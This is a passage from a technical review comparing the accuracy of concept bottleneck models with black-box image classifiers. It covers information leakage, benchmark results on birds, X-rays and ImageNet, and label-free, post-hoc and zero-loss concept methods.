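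The combined model meets the requirement only with its residual switched off, which lowers its accuracy. The small language models that Barbiero and colleagues built on this theory also predict text much less well from concepts alone. In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) describe side channels in general as raising accuracy while letting predictions depend on information that people cannot interpret. Marra is also an author of *The Standard Interpretable Model*.

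The design is still useful because it produces an accurate model without making the concept model inside it worse. Comparing accuracy with the residual on and off also shows how much of the accuracy the concepts cannot account for, which is 25 points in the example.

But the residual cancels any saving in weights. On ResNet-50 features, a linear residual for the 200 bird species needs as many weights as a direct head. Adding the 112-concept path gives the model 61% more weights outside the backbone than the black box has.

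*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) makes the best case for accepting this kind of model. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that real concept sets are usually incomplete, so a model needs some other information to be accurate enough to use. The model should keep that information separate from the concepts so that users can still correct the concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on CUB with only 22 concepts. A model whose head also received 500 unnamed values reached 73.3% task accuracy, against 47.6% for an independently trained CBM that used the concepts alone. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well, and the first benefited more from corrections. That benefit required an extra training term that penalised wrong labels when all the concepts were set to their true values. Without that term, corrections did not improve the accuracy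 of a similar model with many unnamed values.

The two heads also gave their largest weights to similar concepts, sharing an average of 4.3 of the top five for each species. Two training runs of the concept-only model shared 4.5, so the difference between the heads was no larger than chance would produce. This is good evidence that the accurate model uses its concepts sensibly, but it does not show that the concepts determine its answers. Hundreds of smaller weights on unnamed values can together outweigh five large ones, and the unnamed values probably produced most of the 25.7-point gain.

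Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanations are partial, but argues that a model without leakage could do no better when its concepts are incomplete. That is true of explaining why a bird belongs to its species, but not of explaining why the model gave its answer. If a model uses only yes-or-no concepts, they fully determine each of its answers, including the wrong ones. A person who wants to check the model's reasoning loses that complete explanation by accepting the residual, even if the gain in accuracy is worth it.

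### How sufficient are real concepts?

Researchers cannot predict from theory how much accuracy a model will lose on a particular task, because that depends on how well the concepts separate the labels. They can estimate this separation by training a classifier on people's concept annotations, without the images, and measuring its accuracy.

For CUB, the accuracy a model can reach from concepts depends on which annotations are treated as true. In the usual version, each species has its own pattern of values, so a model given those values can reach 100%. Saralajew and colleagues instead used the original annotations, which record what a worker marked in each photograph. They tried logistic regression, a small neural network and boosted decision trees, and the best test accuracy was 37.5%.

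The two kinds of annotation disagree on about 18% of image–concept pairs because of hidden parts, workers' mistakes and differences between birds of the same species. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat 37.5% as a rough reference rather than a strict limit. Workers' errors lower this figure, and a model could legitimately exceed it by using details in the image that are missing from the annotations, such as the exact shade of a wing labelled only "red".

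Few other concept sets are likely to separate the labels as completely as the one in the usual version of CUB. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that labelling many concepts on every example is expensive, and that it is hard to know in advance which ones a task will need. Methods that find concepts automatically avoid the labelling but tend to be less accurate than black boxes. Espinosa Zarlenga takes this as a sign that the concepts they find are also incomplete.

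## How accurate are models trained on human-labelled concepts?

When people supply the concept labels, a CBM usually comes within a few accuracy points of a black box on the same backbone, and sometimes does better. The large losses occur in hard models whose concepts don't separate the task labels. Most of the models below have about as many total weights as their black boxes, or more, so these comparisons test accuracy rather than size.

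### Knee X-rays and birds

In 2020, Koh and colleagues compared CBMs with black boxes on two tasks. The CUB bird task used 112 concepts and a fine-tuned Inception-v3 backbone. The other task, grading arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, used a fine-tuned ResNet-18 and ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Each black box was the same network as the CBM, trained without the concept loss.

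The X-ray results are root mean square errors (RMSE), which measure the typical distance between predicted and true grades and give large mistakes extra weight.

| Model | X-ray error (lower is better) | Bird accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CBM, independent training | 0.435 | 76.0% |
| CBM, sequential training | 0.418 | 75.7% |
| CBM, joint training | 0.418 | 80.1% |
| Black box | 0.441 | 82.5% |
| Multitask network, no bottleneck | 0.425 | 83.8% |

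On the X-rays, the sequential and joint concept bottleneck models (CBMs) had about 5% less error than the black box. This task suits a CBM unusually well because radiologists use the same concepts when they assign the grade. On the birds, the jointly trained CBM was 2.4 points less accurate than the black box, and CBMs trained with the other two schemes were nearly 7 points less accurate.

The multitask network helps explain the bird result. It learns to predict the concepts and the species side by side, so it benefits from the concept labels without having to base its species predictions on the concepts. It beat the black box by 1.3 points and the joint CBM by 3.7. The concept labels therefore seem to have improved the features, while the bottleneck reduced accuracy by more than the 2.4-point gap between the black box and the joint CBM suggests.

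Corrections changed the ranking of the training schemes. Correcting just two concepts reduced the X-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Once all ten were correct, the independent model was the most accurate, although it had been the least accurate of the three CBMs without corrections. A joint model with a very low weight on the concept loss became slightly less accurate when given the true concept values, because its concept scores no longer matched the named concepts well.

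### Birds on the wrong background

A classifier can learn to recognise a bird's usual surroundings instead of the bird. To test this, Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of the CUB photographs and pasted them onto new scenes. They gave each species its own type of scene in the training images, then shuffled the scenes for the test images. Black-billed cuckoos, for example, always appeared on forest paths in the training images but in coffee shops in the test images.

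The black box classified 37.3% of these test images correctly, compared with 50.4% to 51.8% for the three CBMs. Koh and colleagues explain that many species share a concept such as "black wing", so the concept predictor is trained on it against many backgrounds and is less likely to associate it with any one of them. This sharing doesn't help a black box that predicts the species directly.

The protection was only partial, as the CBMs still got about half the birds wrong and made roughly twice as many concept errors as on the original photographs. Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and do not expect every concept set to help. For example, if people had labelled "near water" as a concept, a CBM could have depended on the background just as heavily.

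### A vector for each concept

In a plain CBM, the head receives one number per concept. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, gave it a vector instead. For each concept, a concept embedding model (CEM) computes two vectors from the image: v⁺, which represents the concept as present, and v⁻, which represents it as absent. A scoring function uses both to estimate the probability p that the concept is present. The head then receives a mixture:

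v = p v⁺ + (1 − p) v⁻

If p is 0.1 for "red wing", the mixture is 90% v⁻ and 10% v⁺. A user who sees a red wing can set p to 1, so that the head receives only v⁺. During training, the team replaced each p with the true value a quarter of the time so that the head would learn to respond to corrections.

This design greatly widens the bottleneck. With 16 numbers per vector, 112 concepts give the head 1,792 numbers, almost as many as the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50. The model computes both vectors from the image, so either can contain details unrelated to the concept's name, and correcting a concept only chooses between the two vectors.

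The extra capacity makes CEMs accurate even with very few concepts. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used six concepts for a task with 256 classes, more than six yes-or-no values alone could separate. The CEM beat a network trained without concepts by about 5 points.

In another test, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained a CEM on 28 of the bird concepts, then used a linear model to predict the other 84 from its vectors. The predictions were 94.3% accurate, against 91.8% for a CBM with the same number of values, most of them unnamed. They take this as a sign that the vectors are meaningful. It also shows that the vectors contain information about properties outside the model's list of concepts.

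### Hard concepts that depend on each other

Hard CBMs pass only yes-or-no values to the head, which leaves much less room for other information. The usual way to build one is to train the concept predictor and the head independently, but *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that this lowers accuracy because the two cannot adapt to each other. It credits Havasi and colleagues with two remedies from 2022: a side channel that is also limited to yes-or-no values, and the autoregressive CBM (AR-CBM), which predicts concepts one after another.

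In an AR-CBM, a separate small network predicts each concept from the image features and all the earlier concepts. After predicting that a bird's belly is yellow, for example, the model can assign a higher probability to a yellow breast. To make a prediction, it samples the full list of concepts many times, one concept at a time. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) found that this took 15 times as long as prediction with an ordinary hard CBM.

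The stochastic CBM (SCBM) models all the concepts jointly by predicting an average score for each one and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the scores tend to rise and fall together. It draws random sets of scores from this distribution, converts them to yes-or-no values and averages the head's predictions across these sets.

The matrix also lets one correction update the other concepts. When a user corrects concept j, the average score s of any other concept i changes as follows:

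change in sᵢ = (Σᵢⱼ / Σⱼⱼ) × change in sⱼ

Suppose the model misses that a warbler is mainly yellow. The scores are log-odds, so 0 means a probability of 50%. The user's correction raises the score for "mainly yellow" from −1 to 2, a change of 3. If the ratio for "yellow crown" is 0.8, its score rises by 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, for example from −0.5 to 1.9. That raises its probability from 38% to 87% without the user needing to look at the crown.

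Koh and colleagues' rule sets a corrected concept to the 95th percentile of its training scores. If the model's original score is already higher, a user who confirms the concept lowers its score and pushes related concepts in the wrong direction. Vandenhirtz and colleagues instead choose a score that always moves towards the user's answer and stays within a plausible range.

An SCBM can use one "global" matrix for all images or predict a separate "amortized" matrix for each image. The amortized version needs many more weights, about 13 million for 112 concepts if a single layer predicts the matrix from ResNet-50 features.

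Before any corrections, the designs that Vandenhirtz and colleagues compared had task accuracies between 67.7% and 69.9% on the birds. After a few corrections, the SCBMs were the most accurate. The AR-CBM matched them only when users had corrected nearly all the concepts. CEMs improved less with corrections, but the team had left out the random replacement of p that trains CEMs to use them.

*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) extends the covariance matrix to a side channel, so correcting "red wing" also adjusts any unnamed values that tend to accompany red wings. This could help in cases like the earlier four-species example, where a mistaken residual kept species D ahead after the user had corrected the concept. However, a correction then has different effects with the side channel on and off, which violates Barbiero and colleagues' consistency condition.

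### Soft scores with less room for other information

The minimal CBM (MCBM), introduced in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, keeps soft scores but penalises variation that the concept doesn't explain. For each image, its loss has this form:

L = task loss + β × concept loss + γ × Σⱼ (zⱼ − tⱼ)²

Here zⱼ is the score for concept j, and the target tⱼ is +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The positive numbers β and γ weight the terms. For a bird without red wings, the penalty pulls the "red wing" score towards −3, whatever the species. Random noise added during training masks any small remaining differences between species.

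Raising γ makes an MCBM behave more like a hard model. In one experiment on MPI3D, a set of images generated from known factors, the task was to identify an object's shape from concepts that carry little information about shape. The black box and the plain CBM were almost perfect, while the AR-CBM and the SCBM each scored 24.2%. The MCBM scored 92.7% with a low γ, 46.0% with a medium γ and 24.9% with a high γ. Every CBM predicted the concepts perfectly, so the differences in their accuracy came entirely from other information the head could learn from the concept scores.

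On CUB, the same change mattered much less. With concepts from 12 groups of attributes, the black box scored 77.4% and the plain CBM 77.6%. The MCBM's accuracy fell from 78.3% with a low γ to 73.5% with a high γ. The authors argue that such a drop isn't a defect, because the model has stopped using information its concepts don't describe.

### Six models on one backbone

These papers use different backbones and training settings, so their accuracies are hard to compare. CBM-Bench, which Alshami and colleagues published in November 2026, tests all the designs on a ResNet-50 and averages three training runs. It adds two datasets whose concepts are visible parts of objects. Pascal-Part has 89 parts for 20 classes, and PartImageNet has 40 parts for 158 classes.

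| Model | Concept values | CUB | Pascal-Part | PartImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR-CBM | hard | 72% | 58% | 9% |
| SCBM, amortized | hard | 73% | 70% | 10% |
| SCBM, global | hard | 73% | 52% | 10% |
| Plain CBM | soft | 70% | 80% | 71% |
| CEM | soft | 73% | 81% | 75% |
| MCBM | soft | 74% | 83% | 72% |
| Black box | none | 73% | 89% | 77% |

On CUB, every model's accuracy is within 3 points of the black box's, and hard models do as well as soft ones. This is consistent with the dataset, whose cleaned yes-or-no values are enough to tell all 200 species apart.

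In PartImageNet, by contrast, the concepts are parts such as "snake head", "reptile foot" and "car body", which belong to only 11 kinds of object. Every species of snake has a snake head and a snake body, so these concepts can identify a snake but not its species. If all 158 classes were equally common, a model that could recognise only the 11 kinds would be right about 7% of the time (11/158). Differences in which parts are visible provide a few more clues, but when Alshami and colleagues trained an oracle, a classifier that receives the true concept values, it reached only about 12% accuracy.

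The hard models' accuracy of 9% to 10% is therefore close to the best they could achieve. They predicted 98% of the concept values correctly, so better concept prediction would hardly help. The soft models were about 60 points more accurate than the oracle with the same 40 concepts, but only because their concept scores carry information that the names of the parts don't describe.

The Pascal-Part results are harder to interpret because Alshami and colleagues do not give an oracle's accuracy for the dataset. It has many more concepts than classes, but some, such as "head" and "torso", apply to several kinds of animal. Insufficient concepts cannot fully explain the results, though, because the two SCBMs used the same concept set and both had 96% concept accuracy, yet their task accuracies were 18 points apart. Alshami and colleagues also report that hard models are difficult to train.

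The MCBM had the best task accuracy among the CBMs on two of the three datasets, but its concept accuracy on CUB was only 72%, lower than if it had always predicted "absent". In the MCBM's original paper, its concept accuracy on CUB was about 96%, so there was probably a problem with the benchmark's version of the model or its settings. The MCBM's 74% task accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model can match a black box while predicting its concepts well. The CEM and the two SCBMs are better evidence, with 73% task accuracy and 96% concept accuracy.

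### What is a 73% baseline worth?

A black box that identifies 73% of the CUB birds is weak by current standards. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) reports 79.8% for a linear classifier on the visual features of LLaVA, a general-purpose model that answers questions about images. Fine-tuning LLaVA on the task raised this to as much as 86.3%. *H3Former* (2025) lists specialised classifiers from 2020 to 2023 that score between 88.4% and 91.9%. The best CBM in the benchmark is thus about 18 points behind a bird classifier from 2022.

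A stronger backbone explains only part of this difference. One system in that list reached 90.2% with a ResNet. Koh and colleagues' joint CBM scored 80.1% in 2020, higher than every model in the CBM-Bench table, including the black box.

The benchmark's training setup is probably part of the reason. Alshami and colleagues used the same basic settings for most of their models, cropped the images to 224 × 224 pixels and trained on 4,796 of the 5,994 images outside the test set. They say they chose CUB for its concept labels and did not aim for the best possible bird recognition.

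The benchmark shows that adding a concept layer to an ordinary network lowers accuracy only slightly. The strongest black box in these three bird comparisons, Koh and colleagues', reached 82.5%, and the best CBM in that comparison was 2.4 points behind. These results therefore don't show that a CBM can match a network that identifies 90% of birds. The concept set does not rule this out, since the true concept values in this version of CUB separate every species.

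### When scarce data favours concepts

Concept labels give a model more to learn from in each image. On the knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues found that a sequential CBM trained on about 25% of the data performed as well as the black box trained on all of it. The effect was much weaker on the birds. The joint CBM was slightly more accurate than the black box when there were few training images, and the other two CBMs were less accurate than the black box at every amount of data.

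Koh and colleagues analysed a simple case to show when such savings should occur. They assumed that the concepts are a linear function of the input plus noise, and that the label is a linear function of the concepts plus noise. With many training examples, an independently trained CBM compares with a direct model as follows:

excess error of CBM / excess error of direct model ≤ ((k/d) σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

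Excess error is a model's error minus that of the best possible predictor. The input has d dimensions and there are k concepts. The amount of noise is σ_Y² in the label and σ_C² in the concepts.

Suppose there are 10 concepts, 100 input dimensions and ten times as much noise in the label as in the concepts. Setting σ_Y² = 1 and σ_C² = 0.1 gives a ratio of (0.1 + 0.1) / 1.1, or about 0.18. Excess error in linear regression is inversely proportional to the number of examples, so the CBM would need about 18% as many examples to reach the same error. If the concepts were ten times as noisy as the label, the ratio would be about 0.92, and the CBM would need almost as many examples.

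The X-ray task fits the favourable case because radiologists assess its ten concepts and use them to assign the grade. Untrained workers labelled CUB's 112 concepts. The formula also assumes that the concepts contain everything the input reveals about the label. On a task like PartImageNet, where they don't, a hard CBM would stay near 12% accuracy no matter how many training images it had.

One way to relax this requirement is to let the head use more than the concepts. Opsahl and Antun (2024), in *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models*, designed three such models for accuracy rather than explanation. Two add a path around the bottleneck. One of these sums the outputs of the two paths before the head, and the other concatenates them. The third model predicts concepts at several depths in the network and gives them all to the head, along with the last hidden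 layer.

Opsahl and Antun tested these hybrids on subsets of CUB and on ConceptShapes, a synthetic dataset they created. Each ConceptShapes image shows two shapes, such as a triangle and a hexagon, and the pair of shapes is the class. The concepts are properties such as the shapes' colours, their outlines and the background. In the main tests, they gave each concept its class's usual value 98% of the time and trained on 50 to 250 images per class. The hybrids were generally more accurate than a plain CBM and a network without concepts, especially when data were scarce.

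The models' accuracy on CUB did not come from predicting the concepts well. In about half the test images, every concept-based model got at least 15 of the 112 concepts wrong, which Opsahl and Antun consider about as bad as guessing. They blame the dataset's ambiguous labels, but Koh and colleagues' CBMs made only about four errors per image. The frozen features may be a better explanation, since Opsahl and Antun kept their ResNet-18 backbone frozen while Koh and colleagues fine-tuned theirs. On ConceptShapes, where Opsahl and Antun trained the whole network, the models learned the concepts properly.

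The CBM needs fewer X-rays than the black box but more labels. For every 100 X-rays the black box uses, each with one grade, the CBM needs only 25, but each of those requires a grade and ten concept values, which makes 275 labels in all. Koh and colleagues expect the extra labelling to be worthwhile when a new example requires an invasive or expensive procedure, and a doctor who is already examining the image can add the concept values with little extra work.

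## How accurate are they when nobody labels the concepts?

ImageNet has more than a million training images, so labelling each one with a few thousand concepts would take billions of judgements. Researchers avoid this by having a vision-language model score the concepts, using a small set of examples to locate concepts inside a trained network, or searching a trained network's features for recurring patterns and naming them afterwards.

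Most models built without concept labels come within about 6 points of their black boxes' accuracy, and one from 2026 outperforms its black box. However, many of these black boxes are only linear probes on frozen features.

### A language model lists the concepts and CLIP scores them

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, built what they describe as the first CBM for ImageNet. Their label-free CBM takes a trained backbone and adds a concept layer in four steps:

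1. **List the concepts.** The language model GPT-3 names the features that identify each class, the things usually seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to. Filters delete long phrases, near-synonyms, concepts that CLIP barely detects in the training images, and concepts too close to a class name. Without the last filter, the model could explain "orange" with "an orange fruit".
2. **Score them.** CLIP compares every concept with every training image. The result is a table with one row per image and one column per concept.
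3. **Train the concept layer.** Each concept gets a set of weights on the backbone's features. Training adjusts them until the concept's scores rise and fall with CLIP's column for it. The measure of agreement standardises both sets of scores and cubes them, so a score of 3 counts as 27 while a score of 1 stays at 1. This gives most influence to the images that show the concept clearly. The team then drops any concept whose agreement on new images is below 0.45, where 1 is perfect.
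4. **Train the head.** A sparse linear head learns to predict the label, with 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class.

The finished model no longer needs GPT-3 or CLIP. But it learned its concepts from CLIP's scores, which can be wrong for individual images, according to *A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations* (2026).

On ImageNet, the black box was a ResNet-50 fully trained for the task, and the CBM reused its features. The black box scored 76.1%, and the CBM, with 4,505 concepts, scored 72.0%, about 4.2 points lower. Oikarinen and colleagues also trained an equally sparse head directly on the ResNet's features, which scored 74.4%. So about 1.8 points of the loss came from making the head sparse, and the other 2.4 came from using the concepts.

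Concepts can make a sparse head more accurate. On Places365, a set of scene photographs, with a ResNet-50 backbone trained on ImageNet, the CBM scored 43.7%, compared with 38.5% for the sparse head without concepts and 48.6% for the standard head. A likely reason is that each concept score combines many of the backbone's features, so 30 weights on concepts draw on more information than 30 weights on single features.

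According to Tapli and colleagues, a later method, VLG-CBM, uses an object detector to label concepts in particular regions of an image, whereas label-free CBM relies on CLIP's score for the whole image.

### Fitting concept directions inside a trained network

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, start from the idea that a trained network may already represent a concept such as "stripes" as a direction among its features. To find it, they pass 50 images with stripes and 50 without through the frozen network. A linear classifier then finds the flat boundary that best separates the two sets of feature vectors, and the concept's direction v is the one at right angles to that boundary. A new image with features z gets the score:

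score = (z · v) / ‖v‖²

For example, if v = (3, 4) and z = (2, 1), the score is (6 + 4) / 25 = 0.4. A sparse linear head predicts the label from these scores.

This method still needs people to label some images. For 170 concepts it takes 17,000 labels, far fewer than the 8.5 million needed to label every concept on all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100. The labelled images can also come from a different dataset. If there are none and the backbone is CLIP, the vector for a concept's name, such as "stripes", can serve as the concept's direction.

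On CIFAR-100, with a frozen CLIP ResNet-50, the post-hoc CBM scored 52.0% using 170 general concepts for objects, settings and textures. The black box, a linear probe on the same features, scored 70.1%, which is 18.1 points higher. Yuksekgonul and colleagues suspect that the concepts were too coarse to separate 100 classes. With 527 concepts taken from text, accuracy rose to 60.0%.

The method did much better at telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones. The black box here was an Inception network already trained on the same images. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen malignant lesion above a randomly chosen benign one. With only eight concepts, the CBM scored 0.947 and the black box 0.963. On lesions from another collection, the CBM scored 0.736 and a linear probe 0.821. Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe both results as matching the original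 model, but in the second the CBM did substantially worse.

Their bird result is hard to interpret. They report 58.8% accuracy for the CBM with 112 concepts and 61.2% for its black box, a ResNet-18 trained on CUB. Oikarinen and colleagues took their ResNet-18 from the same public collection but list it at 76.7%. The CBM trails the first baseline by 2.4 points and the second by 17.9. The smaller gap may still be fair if something in the first team's setup lowered the accuracy of both models, but the papers don't show whether that happened.

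To recover lost accuracy, Yuksekgonul and colleagues add a linear residual after training and fixing the concept model. The residual, which uses no named concepts, raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 52.0% to 68.0%.

*Concepts from Representations* (2026) presents a newer post-hoc method that extracts concepts from the network's own features instead of starting from a fixed list. A multimodal language model names and scores the concepts. The method then rebuilds each image's feature vector from a small number of them and classifies the rebuilt vector.

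### Finding patterns first and naming them afterwards

A list written in advance may include concepts that the backbone cannot detect. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, avoid this by starting with what CLIP already represents. Their model, DN-CBM, uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to turn CLIP's feature vector a into a longer list of activations h, most of them zero, and to reconstruct a from that list. Training minimises:

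L = ‖â − a‖² + λ Σⱼ |hⱼ|

Here â is the reconstruction. The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises using many entries at once. Each entry contributes its own vector in CLIP's space to the reconstruction. Rao and colleagues name each entry after the word whose CLIP vector is closest to the entry's vector, choosing from the 20,000 most common English words.

Each entry can only be named with a word from the vocabulary. One entry responded to bridges, and when the team removed "bridge" from the vocabulary, the closest remaining word was the name of a city known for its bridges.

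DN-CBM scored 72.9% on ImageNet with a frozen CLIP ResNet-50 and 8,192 concepts, 0.4 points below a linear probe on the same features (73.3%). But its concept bottleneck is eight times as wide as the 1,024 features it is computed from. The path through the concepts has about 16.6 million weights, compared with 1.0 million for a direct head.

Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, find their patterns with non-negative matrix factorisation. This method approximates every feature vector as a sum of shared patterns and allows no negative amounts, so patterns can add up but not cancel out. Their model, UCBM, then measures how similar an image's features are to each pattern and applies a gate:

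gated score = max(0, similarity − threshold)

With a threshold of 0.5, a similarity of 0.8 becomes 0.3 and a similarity of 0.4 becomes zero. The model learns a separate threshold for each concept.

UCBM's gate addresses a problem with sparse heads. Each class may use only 30 concepts, but different classes use different ones, so nearly all the concepts affect the choice among 1,000 classes. Schrodi and colleagues counted an average of 4,238 active concepts per ImageNet image in a label-free CBM and 21 in UCBM.

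With 3,000 concepts available, UCBM scored 79.0%, compared with 80.9% for the fully trained ResNet-50 it came from. Without the gate and a related training step, it scored 79.6%, so making the explanations much shorter lowered accuracy by about half a point. The published version, *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2025), got its best results by keeping a fixed number of the highest-scoring concepts. UCBM's main drawback is that its concepts have no names until a person looks at the images that activate them most, which is slow for 3,000 concepts.

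*DCBM* (Prasse, Knab and colleagues, 2024) uses pieces of images as concepts. A segmentation or detection network cuts regions such as a beak or a wheel out of the training images. CLIP turns each crop into a vector, and a clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into 2,048 groups. The centre of each group becomes a concept, named after the closest English word. For ImageNet, 50 images per class (about 4% of the training set) were enough.

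With a frozen CLIP ViT-L/14, a large vision transformer, DCBM scored 82.4% on CUB, compared with 85.7% for a linear probe. The gap was larger on ImageNet, at 6.0 points. Rao and colleagues did better on ImageNet with general-purpose concepts, but they acknowledge that their sparse autoencoder found few fine-grained concepts, such as parts of a bird's body.

### How the gap depends on the black box

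| Model | Task and backbone | Black box | Black-box accuracy | CBM accuracy | Gap (points) | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | fully trained network | 76.1% | 72.0% | −4.2 | 4,505 |
| Post-hoc CBM | CIFAR-100, CLIP ResNet-50 | linear probe | 70.1% | 52.0% | −18.1 | 170 |
| DN-CBM | ImageNet, CLIP ResNet-50 | linear probe | 73.3% | 72.9% | −0.4 | 8,192 |
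| UCBM | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | fully trained network | 80.9% | 79.0% | −1.9 | 3,000 |
| DCBM | CUB, CLIP ViT-L/14 | linear probe | 85.7% | 82.4% | −3.3 | 2,048 |

DN-CBM has the smallest gap in the table, but UCBM is 6 points more accurate on the same task. DN-CBM is 0.4 points behind its linear probe, 3.2 behind the ResNet-50 that Oikarinen and colleagues used, and 8.0 behind the stronger version that Schrodi and colleagues used. The linear probe uses CLIP's frozen ResNet-50, while the other two networks learned to classify ImageNet directly.

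The gap between a CBM and a black box does not grow when the black box is fully trained, as long as the CBM uses the same trained features. In Rao and colleagues' tests, Label-free CBM was 5.8 points behind a linear probe on frozen CLIP ResNet-50 features, but 4.2 points behind the first fully trained ResNet-50 and 2.8 behind the stronger one. Training a network on the task probably groups its features by class, which makes them easier to summarise with concepts.

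The gap grows when only the black box's backbone can be fine-tuned. In the earlier LLaVA results on birds, fine-tuning beat a linear classifier by up to 6.5 points, so a CBM that only matched the linear classifier would trail the fine-tuned model by as much.

Most of these results predate 2025, and newer methods have narrowed the gap between CBMs and linear probes. Tapli and colleagues do this by distillation, training the CBM to match a linear probe's predictions as well as the correct labels. This does not narrow the gap between a linear probe and a fine-tuned network.

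### Zero loss by construction

*Concept Bottleneck Model with Zero Performance Loss* (Wang, Popel and Sulam, 2025) converts a black box into a concept model that makes exactly the same predictions. Its method, CBM-zero, maps the network's features to concept scores with an invertible function, so the original features can be recovered exactly from the scores. The label prediction then becomes a weighted sum of concepts.

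An invented example with two features shows how this works. Suppose a black box computes its score for a species as 3z₁ + z₂, and define two concept scores:

"striped chest" = z₁ + z₂

"white throat" = z₁ − z₂

The black box's score then equals 2 × "striped chest" + 1 × "white throat". For an image with z = (2, 1), the black box gives 6 + 1 = 7. The concept scores are 3 and 1, which give the same result, 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7.

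We could instead define "striped chest" as z₁ + 2z₂ and "white throat" as z₂. The same black box is then 3 × "striped chest" − 5 × "white throat". The concept scores for the image are 4 and 1, and the total is again 7. Every prediction is unchanged, but a white throat now counts against the species instead of for it.

Zero loss follows from invertibility and would hold even if the concept names were shuffled, so it doesn't show which explanation is right. Similarly, *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* found that random directions can preserve accuracy. Whether the "striped chest" concept responds to stripes depends on how the map was trained and needs a separate test. Wang and colleagues report that CBM-zero's explanations are comparable to those of other CBMs.

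Zero loss shows that a network can keep its accuracy while a user reads and edits its predictions in another set of coordinates, whether the original network is a linear probe or a fully fine-tuned model. The converted model also keeps all the original's mistakes.

An invertible map cannot make the concept set small, because it needs as many outputs as there are features. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so if people name only 112 concepts, the remaining information must go into 1,936 unnamed outputs. A linear map of this size has about 4.2 million weights, ten times as many as the direct head for 200 bird species.

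*Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) uses a related approach and reports minimal loss of accuracy on five benchmarks. It trains a projection into a concept space to preserve the similarities between images and texts and to allow CLIP's original vectors to be reconstructed. Its black-box baseline is CLIP's zero-shot classifier, which compares images with class names and has no training on the task. This baseline is even easier to match than a linear probe. In Rao and colleagues' comparison on ImageNet with CLIP ViT-L/14, the zero-shot classifier scored 75.3% and the probe 83.9%.

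### Training the concept scores

In *Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models*, Zhong, Zou and colleagues (2026) report that their model, CoAt-CBM, is more accurate than a linear probe on the same CLIP ViT-L/14. Earlier methods usually compare each concept with a single vector for the whole image, which can blur small details. CLIP also produces a vector for each patch of the image, and CoAt-CBM learns which patches matter for each concept.

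Each concept i has a trainable query qᵢ. The model compares qᵢ with the vector for each patch and the vector for the whole image, converts the results into weights that sum to 1, and averages the vectors using those weights. The concept's score is the cosine similarity between this average and CLIP's vector for the concept's description. The score for "white throat" can therefore depend mainly on the patches that show the throat.

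The descriptions come from GPT-3.5, which works from reference texts about each class. A contrastive loss trains the scores to be higher for concepts listed under the image's class than for all the others:

L = −log [ P / (P + N) ]

P is the sum of exp(s/τ) over the scores s of the class's own concepts, and N is the same sum over the other concepts. τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate each sum. Nobody labels individual images, so every image of a species counts as showing the same concepts, as in the cleaned CUB labels.

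On CUB, CoAt-CBM scored 89.1%, compared with 85.5% for the linear probe, 84.3% for a 2025 method called HybridCBM and 79.0% for label-free CBM. That is within the range of the specialised bird classifiers mentioned earlier. On CIFAR-100, CoAt-CBM scored 89.2%, against 87.3% for the probe. Its improvement over earlier CBMs was largest on a skin disease dataset, where it scored 82.5%, compared with 51.5% for HybridCBM and 79.3% for the probe.

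Zhong and colleagues also compared CoAt-CBM with a black box whose image encoder they had adapted with LoRA. CoAt-CBM averaged 90.0% across their datasets, compared with 87.1% for the LoRA model and 86.8% for the linear probe, so adapting the encoder narrowed CoAt-CBM's lead only slightly. But they did not test a fully fine-tuned CLIP.

CoAt-CBM also has trainable attention over patches, which the linear probe lacks, so the comparison gives it an advantage unrelated to concepts. It trains more weights too. Each query has 2,048 weights, so even one concept per bird species would take 409,600, compared with 153,600 for a linear head on CLIP's 768 features. A fairer black-box baseline would use the same attention module without named concepts.

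One of the team's own experiments suggests that most of the gain comes from this module. They removed the contrastive loss and asked GPT-4o whether the highest-scoring concepts were relevant to each image:

| Dataset | Contrastive loss | Task accuracy | Relevant concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | no | 88.5% | 37.6% |
| CUB | yes | 89.1% | 72.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | no | 98.4% | 9.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | yes | 98.5% | 89.6% |

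On CUB, the model without the loss was already 3.0 points ahead of the linear probe, even though most of its top concepts were irrelevant. Making the concepts relevant added only 0.7 points. This is still encouraging, because much better concepts did not reduce accuracy. But the relevance figures, like concept accuracy on CUB, could be high simply because the model recognised the species.

### When the test images change

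Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2024) found in *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts* that concepts often fail to make CBMs built on large pretrained networks more robust. In principle they should help, because a striped chest is still striped in a blurry photograph, but a post-hoc CBM that matched or beat a linear probe on familiar data could fall behind it when the data changed.

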